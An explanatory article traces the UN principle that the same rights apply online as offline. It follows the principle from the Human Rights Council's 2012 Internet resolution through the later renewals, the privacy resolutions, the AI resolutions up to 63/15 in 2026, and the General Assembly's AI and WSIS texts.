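# The UN principle of "same rights online as offline" and its extension to artificial intelligence

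## The 2012 resolution and its reaffirmations

On 5 July 2012 the UN Human Rights Council affirmed that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online". The Council has repeated this wording each time it renewed the resolution and has also used it in resolutions on privacy. In recent years UN bodies have extended the principle to artificial intelligence (AI), where it concerns the rights of people affected by the technology, not rights for AI systems.

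The commitments governments made in the 2012 sentence depend on older law and on how the UN makes its texts.

### What binds whom

The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the Human Rights Council's 47 member states for three-year terms. It created the Council in 2006 to replace the Commission on Human Rights, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's report on the 2012 resolution. A group of states drafts a resolution, and other states then bargain over it in open "informal negotiations". They can propose changes until it is adopted, according to Global Partners Digital's *The UNHRC 38th Session* (2024). The Council adopts resolutions by consensus or by a vote. Adoption without a vote means only that no state asked for one. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass, and can dissociate itself by declaring that it does not join the consensus.

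The Council's resolutions on these matters do not bind states, and neither do the General Assembly's, which are recommendations. Treaties bind the states that ratify them, and the most important one here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy in Article 17 and expression in Article 19. The Council's resolutions also cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which addresses every UN member but is not a treaty. A government that has ratified the Covenant and jails a blogger for a critical post may well be breaching the Covenant, but it cannot breach the 2012 resolution in the same sense. The resolution records that governments read their existing obligations as applying to the Internet, which helps anyone arguing this in a parliament or a court.

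Article 19 also sets the limits of the right. A government may restrict expression if the restriction meets three conditions, which lawyers call the three-part test:

- A law must provide for the restriction.
- It must serve a permitted aim: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

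The Council used nearly the same formula for demonstrations in its *Promotion and Protection of Human Rights in the Context of Peaceful Protests* (2018), which requires any restriction to be "necessary and proportionate to further a legitimate aim". If a government shut down a whole country's Internet to stop one false rumour, it might be able to cite a statute, and public order is a legitimate aim. But the shutdown would very probably fail the third condition, necessity and proportionality, since millions of people would lose their means of communication because of a few posts.

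The same rights are therefore subject to the same permitted restrictions online. Within weeks of the adoption, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, pointed out that the 2012 text cites Article 19, which lets states restrict expression. EFF also cited the safeguard in the UN's commentary on the Covenant that restrictions "may not put in jeopardy the right itself".

The principle is also difficult to apply to companies, because most online activity runs over private services and the Covenant binds states. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states have a duty to protect people from abuse, companies have a responsibility to respect people's rights, and people who suffer harm should have a remedy. Companies meet their responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, which means finding, preventing and accounting for harm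 to people's rights. "Responsibility" is a deliberately weaker word than "duty". In 2014 Ecuador's delegation complained that victims of corporate abuse had "only voluntary norms" to rely on, as Intellectual Property Watch reported in *UN Human Rights Council Adopts Resolutions on Internet, Corporate Responsibility* (2014), and the Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to begin work on a binding treaty. The Principles nevertheless remain the Council's standard reference. In July 2026 the Council extended its working group on business and human rights for three more years, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026).

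### Five paragraphs

The UN Human Rights Council's resolution 20/8, *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2012), is barely a page and a half long. It has five operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Council affirms, asks or decides something.

Paragraph 1 contains the 2012 sentence and continues "in particular freedom of expression", which applies "regardless of frontiers and through any media of one's choice". This phrasing closely follows Article 19 of both the Universal Declaration and the Covenant, which the paragraph cites. This is the best evidence that the Council was not creating a new right, because those texts, drafted in the 1940s and 1960s, already protected expression in any medium. The words "in particular" do not limit the sentence to expression, and the preamble also reaffirms the Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.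 Still, expression is the only right the resolution names, and the word "privacy" does not appear in it.

In paragraph 2 the Council recognizes the Internet's "global and open nature" as a force for development. In paragraph 3 it calls on all states to promote access to the Internet and to cooperate on building communications facilities in all countries. In paragraph 4 it encourages the special procedures, independent experts who report to the Council on a theme or a country, to consider these issues within their existing mandates.

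Paragraph 5 is the only paragraph that commits anyone to a next step. In it, the Council decides to continue its consideration of human rights "on the Internet and in other technologies". Nothing suggests that the delegates of 2012 had AI in mind, but their wording did not limit the subject to the Internet.

Sweden presented the draft, and its ambassador appeared at a press briefing with those of Brazil, Nigeria, Tunisia, Turkey and the United States. EFF wrote that more than 70 countries backed the text, and Inside Privacy wrote that more than 80 did. The US ambassador, Eileen Chamberlain Donahoe, gave the number of co-sponsors as 85, including 30 Council members, according to AFP's *Human Rights Council backs Internet freedom* (2012). The total can exceed the Council's 47 seats because states without a seat can also co-sponsor. Thirty members is a majority, so an opponent who called a vote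 would have expected to lose.

Intellectual Property Watch reported in *New UN Human Rights Council Resolution On Internet Rights* (2012) that Donahoe called the text the first UN resolution to affirm that rights in the digital realm deserve protection "to the same extent and with the same commitment" as in the physical world. Tunisia's ambassador, Moncef Baati, had a more particular reason to support it, because social networks had played a part in removing President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali the year before.

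AFP reported opposition from China, Russia and India, but not their reasons. In a statement before the adoption, China's delegation argued that online gambling, pornography and hacking increasingly threatened the rights of society and especially of minors, so states had to manage the Internet by law or see "unhealthy and negative information" spread. This argument does not directly contradict the 2012 sentence. It concerns restrictions, and Article 19 lists public morals among their permitted aims. The dispute is over how much a government may block to protect public morals. All three states let the Council adopt the resolution without a vote in 2012. Russia and India showed more of their position in 2016, when both voted to change the text.

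EFF welcomed the resolution as a first step but noted that some of the countries supporting it censored speech at home. Turkey, a main sponsor, censored criticism of its founder, Kemal Atatürk, and Qatar blocked sites critical of its royal family. EFF also objected that the resolution left out online surveillance, which governments were using to track down dissidents.

### The renewals of 2014 and 2016

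The Council has renewed the resolution five times, in 2014, 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2024. The title has hardly changed, and the 2012 sentence is still in paragraph 1. The resolution grew from five operative paragraphs in 2012 to nine in 2014, fifteen in 2016 and twenty in 2018.

Resolution 26/13 of the UN Human Rights Council (2014), adopted without a vote on 26 June 2014, added provisions on education and digital literacy and asked states to consider national Internet policies centred on universal access and human rights. It also covered security for the first time, with a provision that states should address security concerns on the Internet "in accordance with their international human rights obligations". When the sponsors presented the draft, they amended it orally to add a paragraph on combating advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement, which the Gambian newspaper The Point (2026)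 describes as part of an effort at compromise. The Council's sponsorship record for RES/26/13 (2014) lists six main sponsors and 80 co-sponsors.

UN Human Rights Council Resolution 32/13, of 1 July 2016, was the first in the series to address violence against people for what they do online. The Council condemned killings, torture, enforced disappearances and arbitrary detention, and called on states to ensure accountability. It also called for a "human rights-based approach" to expanding Internet access, and added paragraphs on the gender gap in Internet use and on technology that people with disabilities can use. Paragraph 10 condemned "measures to intentionally prevent or disrupt access to or dissemination of information online" where these violate international human rights law. The sponsorship record for RES/32/13 again shows six main sponsors, this time with 74 co-sponsors.

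Belarus, China and Russia, joined on two of the texts by Iran, tabled four amendments:

- Amendment L.85 (2016) rewrote the preamble's list of earlier resolutions. It was the mildest, and one reference it contained, to a resolution on the sexual exploitation of children, does appear in the adopted text.
- Amendment L.86 (2016) rewrote paragraph 1. It added the right to privacy but removed the Universal Declaration and the words "regardless of frontiers and through any media of one's choice".
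- Amendment L.87 (2016) replaced the "human rights-based approach" to access with a "comprehensive and integrated approach".
- Amendment L.88 (2016) inserted a paragraph of concern about racist ideas and incitement online. The adopted text does not contain it.

L.86 appears to strengthen paragraph 1 by adding privacy, which critics had found missing in 2012. But it would have left the Covenant, which China had signed but not ratified, as the only instrument the paragraph cites. It would also have removed the words that protect reading and publishing across borders.

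The Council rejected both L.86 and L.87. *UNHRC: Significant resolution reaffirming human rights online adopted*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, lists 15 states in favour of the change to the "human rights-based approach", with 9 abstaining, and 17 in favour of the change to paragraph 1, with 5 abstaining. The online record of L.86 instead gives the 15 votes in favour and 9 abstentions as the result for L.86, so it is uncertain which tally belongs to which amendment. Neither source lists the votes against. Since the Council has 47 members, at most 23 could have voted against in the first tally and 25 in the second.

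The votes on the amendments were close, but the Council then adopted the resolution without a vote. India, Indonesia and South Africa supported both amendments, and ARTICLE 19 said it was disappointed that they did. Kenya and Congo are among the 17 and also co-sponsored the resolution, so co-sponsoring a resolution like this evidently commits a country to little.

### Encryption, a recorded vote and "meaningful connectivity"

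Resolution 38/7, which the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote on 5 July 2018, extended the series to companies. It was the first in the series to cite the Guiding Principles, and it recognized that companies should base their policies on human rights law. It encouraged businesses to work on encryption and anonymity tools and called on states not to interfere with them, though it allowed restrictions that comply with human rights law. New paragraphs covered remedies, online attacks on women, the safety of journalists and their sources, deliberately misleading information and the protection of personal data. The resolution at least partly addressed ARTICLE 19's criticism, made two years earlier, that the Council had left out encryption and the relationship between states and private companies. Turkey was not among the leading states that Brown, Rizvi and Kim (2018) named before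 the session.

Resolution 47/16 was the first in the series that the UN Human Rights Council put to a vote. The Council adopted it on 13 July 2021 by 43 votes to none, with Cameroon, China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining. Russia, India, Indonesia, Cuba and Bolivia, which had backed the 2016 amendments, voted in favour. Much of the new text responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had moved schooling, health care and work online while almost half the world's population had no internet access. The Council also called for net neutrality, the rule that access providers may not favour some content in return for payment. It used the term "Internet shutdowns" for the first time in the series and asked the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's chief human rights official, to study their trend, causes and legal implications.

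The UN Human Rights Council adopted the sixth text, resolution 57/29, *Promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2024), on 11 October 2024, again without a vote. Sweden led it with Brazil, Tunisia and the United States, and over sixty countries co-sponsored it, according to ARTICLE 19's *UN: Highlights from the 57th session of the Human Rights Council*. Its theme is "meaningful connectivity", which the sponsors' draft, L.28 (2024), defines as access that gives users a safe, accessible and productive experience online at an affordable cost. ARTICLE 19 singled out the resolution's support for small, non-profit and community operators, because large telecommunications companies often have little reason to build in remote areas. The draft also lists commercial spyware among the threats to connectivity and refers to due diligence by companies.

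The Internet text was not among the 28 resolutions the Council adopted at its June and July 2026 session. At its next session, which ended in October, the Council adopted 37 resolutions, including its first devoted to the effect of AI on human rights (Velez, 2026, *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, International Commission of Jurists).

### The parallel line on privacy

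The General Assembly soon filled the surveillance gap that EFF had noticed, adopting resolution 68/167 on the right to privacy in the digital age on 18 December 2013. It returned to the subject in 2014, 2016 and 2020, and the Human Rights Council began its own series of privacy resolutions in 2015. The Internet and privacy resolutions cite each other, and the Council's 2014 Internet resolution already recalls 68/167.

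The UN Human Rights Council's *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023), resolution 54/21 of 12 October 2023, repeats the 2012 sentence in paragraph 4 and adds "including the right to privacy" at the end. The resolution also requires surveillance of communications to rest on a law that is public, clear and precise, and any interference with privacy to meet the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. These conditions closely resemble those of Article 19.

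Resolution 54/21 (2023) goes beyond the Internet resolutions in two passages. In one, the Council notes that automated decisions online can affect people's rights offline, whereas the 2012 sentence was about protecting offline rights online. A credit score or a face match, for example, can harm someone at a bank or a border. In the other, the Council concedes that "some applications" of technologies such as AI and facial recognition "may not be compatible with international human rights law". The Internet resolutions treat the Internet as beneficial but open to misuse by governments, and call for wider access to it. Resolution 54/21 leaves open the possibility that no safeguard would be enough for some uses of a technology.

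### Shutdowns and the record of compliance

The 2016 condemnation of deliberate disruption should be the easiest part of the series to check, because a government either cuts the connection or does not.

ARTICLE 19's summary of paragraph 10 quotes the ban on disrupting access but omits the words that follow, "in violation of international human rights law". Those words let a government argue that its own shutdown passes the three-part test. In 2018 the Council dropped "intentionally" from the operative paragraph, so that a measure's effect on people's ability to seek and share information was enough. In 2021 it listed shutdowns and online censorship as examples of what it was condemning, but it kept the qualifier about international human rights law. The 2021 paragraph can be read as treating every shutdown as a violation or as condemning only the unlawful ones. The preamble favours the narrower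 reading because it refers to shutdowns that "intentionally and arbitrarily" block information. The 2024 draft extended the term "shutdown" to the blocking of communication platforms and called the use of such measures "inconsistent with international law", which moves some way towards the broader reading.

The digital-rights group Access Now had reported 20 state-sponsored shutdowns in 2016 by the time the Council acted that July, according to World Movement for Democracy's *UN Human Rights Council Passes a Resolution on Freedom of Expression Online*. The resolution names no country, but *Reflections on the 32st session of the UN Human Rights Council*, by the East African activist network DefendDefenders, gave two examples of the kind of measure the Council meant, the social media blackouts in Uganda in February and May 2016. All of these incidents came before the resolution was adopted,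 so they illustrate the problem the Council was reacting to but cannot show whether governments changed course afterwards.

A longer run of yearly shutdown counts would show whether the practice persists and which governments resort to it, but would be much less useful for assessing the resolution. The totals depend on whether an afternoon blackout in one district and a national blackout lasting weeks each count as one shutdown, and whether blocking a messaging service counts at all. Totals can also rise partly because more volunteers and better measurement tools detect more cases. Even a perfect count could not show how many shutdowns there would have been without the resolution, or which shutdowns a court would have found lawful.

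The Council's repeated attention to internet shutdowns is some indirect evidence that they have not stopped. It condemned disruption in 2016 and 2018, asked for a study of shutdowns in 2021, and condemned them again in 2024. ARTICLE 19 reported that the Council also covered them in an April 2025 resolution on human rights defenders. Its July 2026 resolution on freedom of expression contains new language on them too, according to *HRC62*, from the International Service for Human Rights.

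The resolution has a poor record as a deterrent but seems to have a better one as a source of language for other institutions. Global Partners Digital's *Some thoughts on the updated UN resolution on human rights* (2018) acknowledged that the text is non-binding but credited the series with influencing national policymakers and guidelines from the Council of the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. That influence is real, but it is hard to link to any particular government's decision not to shut down the Internet. The Internet resolutions do not assign anyone to trace it. They request occasional reports from the High Commissioner and encourage the independent experts to take an interest, but they do not require a government that shuts down its Internet to explain itself to the Council.

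## Human Rights Council resolutions on AI, 2019 to 2026

The Council's work on AI grew out of a separate series of resolutions on "new and emerging digital technologies", which South Korea has led since 2019. The series has four texts so far, and AI became the main subject only in the third, in 2023. In October 2026, another group of states, led by Egypt and Bangladesh, presented the Council's first resolution on AI alone.

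### Two rounds of studies

In its first two resolutions, the Council asked little of governments or companies. In resolution 41/11 of July 2019, it mainly asked its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, to study how new technologies might affect human rights. The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021), resolution 47/23 of 13 July, requested two more reports from the High Commissioner's office, including one on how technology companies apply the UN Guiding Principles. The other was on technical standard-setting, the process in which engineers agree on how products should work, including what data a device records.

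The preambles of resolutions 41/11 and 47/23 both recall that human rights are universal, indivisible and interdependent, but omit the 2012 sentence, a version of which later resolutions add to the same paragraph. Resolution 41/11, adopted in 2019, does recall the Council's 2018 Internet resolution, which contains the sentence, so a lawyer could still trace the connection.

### Resolution 53/29 and the life cycle of AI systems

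Global Partners Digital (2023), which followed the next negotiations closely, wrote that the talks moved from diagnosis to substance. The six lead sponsors, South Korea, Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore, chose AI as the focus. The Council adopted resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), without a vote on 14 July 2023.

Most of its substance on AI is in operative paragraph 3. There the Council highlights the need to respect, protect and promote human rights "throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", which runs from design and development through deployment and use to retirement. It lists six matters that need particular attention:

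- **Harm.** Systems should be safe, and there should be human rights impact assessments, due diligence, human oversight, legal responsibility and effective remedies.
- **Discrimination.** Training data should be "accurate, relevant and representative and audited against encoded bias".
- **Transparency.** People should get an adequate explanation of decisions that AI supports.
- **Data.** Collection, sharing and deletion should be consistent with states' legal obligations and with companies' responsibilities.
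- **Enforcement.** States should strengthen their capacity to oversee AI, where necessary.
- **Disinformation and hate speech.** Research should show how to use AI without spreading either, including in content moderation, while protecting free expression.

The life-cycle wording applies to cases that the 2012 sentence does not. Bias often enters a system when a developer picks the training data, long before the system affects anyone. Much AI is also not "online" in any useful sense. A program that ranks job applicants on an employer's own computer can discriminate without ever connecting to the Internet.

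The Council adds that explanations should take into account the "various levels of human rights risks". A family that loses its housing benefit after an automated check presumably has a claim to a fuller explanation than someone who gets a poor film recommendation. The point has a basis in older law, because the Covenant guarantees a remedy to people whose rights a state has violated, and it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons. But the Council did not define "adequate", so a government could satisfy the paragraph with a form letter.

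The Council made its boldest statement in the preamble, where it stressed that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights". The European Commission had used the term "unacceptable risk" in its 2021 proposal for an AI Act, for practices it wanted to ban. The Council did not say which applications it meant. Just before this statement, it listed facial recognition, tracking, profiling, behavioural prediction, the scoring of individuals and synthetic photorealistic images, but only as uses that can carry serious risks when they lack safeguards. Three months later, its privacy resolution used slightly weaker language, saying that some applications "may not be compatible" with human rights law.

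ARTICLE 19 argued that emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from a face or voice, can never pass the three-part test, and it urged states and companies to ban systems that cannot operate within human rights law. Necessity is the clearest example. If the software cannot reliably tell fear from guilt, using it on travellers at a border does nothing for security, and no safeguard can fix that.

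The Council restated the Guiding Principles' position that companies' responsibility extends to harm directly linked to their products through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it. If a firm licenses a face-recognition model to a reseller that supplies a police force, the firm may therefore have to act if the police cause harm with it. The Council also asked companies to take part in good faith in court cases and other complaint procedures.

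All of this wording is very gentle. In the Internet resolutions the Council "calls upon" states to act, but in paragraph 3 it "highlights the importance of the need" to protect rights without specifying who should act first. In paragraph 2 it only "notes" the Secretary-General's call to put human rights at the centre of technology regulation.

Despite the resolution's gentle phrasing, China and India dissociated themselves from it, as Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* reported. China's representative complained of "controversial content", but the article does not identify that content or give India's reasons. Both countries may have objected to the phrase "human rights-based approach", which the preamble applies to new technologies. China had proposed an amendment to remove it from the Internet resolution in 2016, and India had supported the change. South Korea's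 ambassador, Yun Seong-deok, particularly praised the life-cycle language, and the US ambassador, Michele Taylor, called the text a step forward for the Council.

Dissociation has little legal effect here. India has been a party to the Covenant since 1979 and owes its citizens privacy and equal treatment regardless of its position on resolution 53/29. Dissociation is useful to a government mainly because its diplomats can later deny that the resolution reflects an agreed reading of the law.

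The Council also ordered two reports. The first mapped the UN human rights bodies' existing work on digital technologies and the gaps in it. When the Council debated it in July 2024, the High Commissioner's office said that courts had used the UN's analysis and that companies were getting better at applying the Guiding Principles, according to Geneva Centre (2024). The office was assessing its own work, and the same report found three gaps, the first being poor coordination among the many bodies now active in the field. The second report, on technology companies, reached the Council in 2025 and covered how states and the companies that design, develop and use AI can apply the Guiding Principles, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

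### "Apply" instead of "must also be protected"

In resolution 53/29 (2023), the Council extended the preamble paragraph on the universality of human rights, which now ends by affirming that "the same rights that apply offline also apply online". The Council's 2025 draft of *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* opened with the same paragraph. According to the UN's record, the Council adopted the resolution without a vote on 7 July 2025 as 59/11. The United States, whose ambassador had welcomed the 2023 text, is not among the draft's 40 state sponsors.

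The 2012 sentence refers to rights that people "have" and states that these "must also be protected". The newer clause omits both the people and the requirement. Someone arguing that this is a retreat could point out that "protect" has a technical meaning in human rights law: a state must protect people from abuse by others, including companies, as well as refrain from abuse itself. Protection from abuse by others is the most important part of that duty for AI, because private firms build and run most AI systems.

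But "apply" can also be read as the firmer word. It describes existing law, so a government cannot argue that online protection is a goal for later. It also covers every duty a right creates, including the duty to protect. The preamble of 53/29 ends by emphasizing that all states have a duty "to promote and protect all human rights, online and offline", which restores most of what the shorter clause omits.

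The Council's practice suggests that the delegates saw no difference in substance between the two wordings. It used the new wording in July 2023, returned to the old wording in the privacy resolution that October, and kept the old wording in the Internet resolution of 2024. The change in where the sentence appears probably matters more than the change of verb. In the Internet series, the Council affirms the sentence in operative paragraph 1. In the technology series, the sentence is half of a preamble paragraph, and more specific provisions on AI come later.

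### State duties from design to operation

A right to privacy or equal treatment does not specify what a ministry should check before it buys an AI system. The High Commissioner's office tried to supply that detail in a report published on 18 June 2026. The report has the same name as the South Korean-led series and came out a year after resolution 59/11, so that resolution very probably requested it. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report as an analytical study of states' human rights obligations over the full life cycle of AI systems, with human rights due diligence as its basic concept.

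Under the Guiding Principles, due diligence is mainly a task for companies, but here the office asks it of governments. It starts from the three usual duties of states, which are to respect rights (not violate them), protect them (stop others from violating them) and fulfil them (take positive steps so that people can enjoy them). It then asks what these duties involve when someone designs, develops, procures, sells, deploys or operates AI, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. At each point, a state should identify the risks to people's rights, prevent what it can and provide a remedy for the rest.

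Under this approach, a welfare agency that wants software to flag possible benefit fraud would have roughly the following duties. At the design stage, officials ask whether they need to score every claimant, which is the familiar test of necessity. During development, they check the training data, because if past investigators concentrated on one district, the software will be more likely to flag people who live there. When they negotiate the purchase, they insist on access to test results and a right to audit, since the agency cannot explain a decision if the supplier keeps its basis secret. Once the system is running, they track its errors, give claimants a person to appeal to, and switch it off if the errors persist. The duty to protect also applies to the government as regulator, which would need rules for private banks that use similar software and perhaps for firms that sell it abroad.

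According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the office wants these checks to be continuous and treats policing, welfare, migration and military use as high-risk areas. A single assessment before launch would not be enough, because suppliers update their models and agencies find new uses for them. For example, an agency may approve a tool for sorting letters and be using it to rank asylum claims two years later.

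The report is the office's interpretation and is not binding, although the duties it interprets come from binding treaties. Its weakness is that due diligence requires reasonable care but does not guarantee a result. A government can complete and document every assessment and still run a system that treats people unjustly, and a court would then have to decide whether the care was genuine.

### Resolution 63/15

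At the opening of the Council's September 2026 session, High Commissioner Volker Türk urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, while states brought competing proposals, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). One of those proposals became resolution 63/15, on the implications of AI for the promotion and protection of human rights, which the Council adopted without a vote on 6 October.

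The lead sponsors, Egypt and Bangladesh, each presented the resolution at home as their own achievement. In the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, *مصر تقود مبادرة لاعتماد أول قرار بمجلس حقوق الإنسان حول الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Gomaa, 2026) described it as an Egyptian initiative in partnership with Bangladesh and credited Egypt's mission in Geneva with leading the consultations. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) relied on a press release from Bangladesh's mission that credits Bangladesh with the leading role. The other members of the core group were Algeria, Austria, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. Only 13 states co-sponsored the text, compared with 40 for the draft of 59/11, but they came from four of the UN's regions.

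*Towards a global AI human rights law*, by the international lawyer Yuval Shany for the Institute for Ethics in AI, gives the fullest account of the resolution. The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs, more than twice as many as 53/29. In the first operative paragraph, the Council reaffirms that AI can both help and harm human rights, and that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI. According to Shany, the applicable law may include the law of armed conflict and the principles of the UN Charter as well as human rights law. The Council then calls on states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to take appropriate measures against AI's harmful effects. Those rules should take account of countries' differing circumstances and capacities, and should give people access to information about AI systems.

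The Swiss news agency ATS made the requirements sound stricter. It reported, in La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), that any application that fails to respect human rights must be banned and that a human being must check every decision in which AI plays a part. Both statements are paraphrases, probably of softer language. Read literally, the second would require a person to review every message that a spam filter blocks. Shany quotes the preamble as calling for "meaningful human oversight", which is a more workable standard. On the first point, the Council may well have followed General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024), which asked states to refrain from or cease using systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

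Much of the resolution concerns who gets to build and regulate AI. The Council wants developing countries to take part fully in international discussions on AI rules, and it supports digital public goods, shared infrastructure, training and access to open models. It also supports technology transfer, though on agreed terms, as Gomaa notes, so the technology's owners can refuse. These provisions benefit governments and national industries at least as much as individuals, and they are hard to derive from the idea that people keep the same rights in a new setting. They have a precedent, though, in the 2012 resolution, which called for cooperation on communications facilities in all countries.

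It is uncertain whether 63/15 repeats the 2012 sentence. Shany does not list it among the preamble's standards, and neither ATS nor the civil society groups mention it. The preamble cites both Covenants and earlier Council resolutions, so it at least includes the principle by reference. The statement that international law applies to AI at every stage has the same effect more directly, since nobody has to argue first that an AI system counts as "online".

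The follow-up is modest. According to La Télé, the Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, and the High Commissioner's office is to report within a year of the resolution's adoption. Gomaa says the discussion will cover human rights, capacity-building and the gap between countries, and the report will summarize the discussion and its outcomes. If Gomaa is right, the Council ordered less new research than it did in 2023. No published account mentions a body to check how states implement the resolution.

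### What sponsors and critics made of it

The sponsors see the text as correcting an imbalance. Bangladesh's mission called it balanced and forward-looking because it recognizes what AI can do for development and innovation as well as its effects on rights. According to Gomaa, Egypt gives priority to the right to development, decent work, cultural and linguistic diversity, and keeping the technological gap from widening. Velez, writing for the International Commission of Jurists, also approved of the insistence that technical capacity should not be concentrated in a few hands. This concern is reasonable, because a country that rents all its AI from foreign companies may struggle to inspect or correct the systems that affect its citizens.

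Shany welcomed the resolution but judged that it "falls short in several ways". A year earlier, in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) had argued for an international bill of human rights for AI. A resolution that mostly restates existing law was unlikely to satisfy Shany, who wants new and more specific rights.

In *HRC63* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights, civil society groups welcomed the Council's recognition of AI's effects on economic and social rights and on the environment, and its acknowledgment of how concentrated AI development and its profits are. But they wanted stronger language on groups that already suffer discrimination, and they regretted that the Council's text does not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance or the freedoms of assembly and association.

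Shany's summary of the preamble supports this last complaint. The rights it lists as at risk include privacy, expression, non-discrimination, participation in public affairs and decent work, but not assembly or association. The omission is serious because cameras with face recognition can identify everyone at a demonstration within minutes, and people who expect to be identified may stay at home.

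The Council had done better in 2023, when resolution 53/29 named peaceful assembly and association among the rights that new technologies put at risk and listed facial recognition and tracking among the dangerous uses of AI. Egypt has had a restrictive law on street protests since 2013, which might explain some reluctance. But Austria and Greece were in the same core group as Egypt, and there is no public record of what each country wanted in the negotiations.

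## General Assembly and WSIS+20 texts on AI

The Human Rights Council's resolutions on AI and the General Assembly's texts on AI are both non-binding. Most governments had no vote on the Council's resolutions because they have no seat there, but all can vote in the General Assembly, so none can dismiss its texts as the work of other countries.

### Resolution 78/265

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States introduced it, according to a United Nations press release, and more than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed it, according to UN News (2024). Most of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) concerns development, and it begins with the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not. Human rights are the subject of operative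 paragraph 5, a single long sentence in which the Assembly does three things:

- It emphasizes that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems.
- It calls on states and, "where applicable", others to "refrain from or cease the use" of certain AI systems.
- It reaffirms the 2012 sentence and adds "including throughout the life cycle of artificial intelligence systems".

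Unlike the Council in resolution 53/29, the Assembly used the original wording of the 2012 sentence, put it in an operative paragraph and named AI in the same clause. The wording is slightly odd because it treats the whole life cycle of AI as something that happens "online". The opening words of paragraph 5 still cover offline systems, since they do not mention the Internet.

The call to stop using certain systems covers two kinds. The first is systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This ground is absolute. A program that selects people for detention by their ethnicity would meet it, because even a more accurate version would violate the same right. The second is systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, especially those of people in vulnerable situations. This ground is a matter of degree, since "undue" implies that some risk is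 acceptable. A tool that flags suspected tax fraud might pose an undue risk if nobody reviews its mistakes, but an acceptable one if the tax office adds a proper review.

In a joint statement on ARTICLE 19's website, civil society groups strongly commended this call and stressed that it also addresses actors other than states. But the call covers only the use of a system, not its development or sale, even though the Assembly lists both among the eleven stages of the life cycle. A company that sells the detention program abroad but never runs it therefore falls outside the wording. The Assembly also named no systems and appointed no body to decide which ones qualify, so each government judges its own systems.

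Resolution 78/265 excludes military AI. Its preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as systems "in the non-military domain". Paragraph 5 refers only to "artificial intelligence systems", so a lawyer could argue that the limit does not apply there, but the delegates very probably meant it to apply throughout. Human rights treaties and the law of armed conflict still bind armies, whether or not a resolution mentions them. But the exclusion makes the resolution hard to cite against a targeting system, and it is unclear whether the resolution covers a face-recognition network that the police and the army share.

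Paragraph 6 has more practical detail. It covers human review, redress, impact assessments, and notice and explanation for people affected by automated decisions. But here the Assembly only "encourages" states to act, where appropriate and in line with their national priorities.

### Resolution 78/213 and the Global Digital Compact

On 19 December 2023, three months before resolution 78/265, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/213 on human rights and digital technologies in general. In the preamble, the Assembly affirmed the 2012 sentence unchanged and warned that digital technologies without safeguards can "seriously threaten" human rights. This placed the sentence in a wider context than the Internet, but without the express reference to AI that followed in March 2024.

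The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted at a summit in September 2024. In the Compact, governments pledge to uphold international human rights law throughout the life cycle of "digital and emerging technologies", a broader category than AI. Unlike resolution 78/265, the Compact also provides for an international scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other participants. The Assembly is due to review progress on the Compact in 2027.

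### The World Summit and its ten-year reviews

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005 to spread the benefits of digital technology, especially to poorer countries. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* describes the continuing process as addressing challenges in digital development. Companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. The summit produced "action lines", subjects on which UN agencies coordinate work, and led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting on how to run the Internet. The General Assembly reviewed the process in 2015 and 2025 and plans to do so again in 2035.

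The 2015 review, resolution 70/125, has 71 paragraphs in five sections. The 2025 review, resolution 80/173, has 127 paragraphs in 17 sections, according to RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states. Both reviews have a human rights section that contains the 2012 sentence and reaffirms two articles of the Universal Declaration: Article 19, on expression, and Article 29, on people's duties and the permitted limits on rights. The 2015 human rights section dealt mainly with expression, privacy and the safety of journalists, and the 2015 review had no section on AI.

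The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) has a section on AI and a longer one on human rights. The human rights section includes the life-cycle pledge from the Compact, a commitment to human rights due diligence, and a call for companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles. It also covers surveillance technology and Internet shutdowns.

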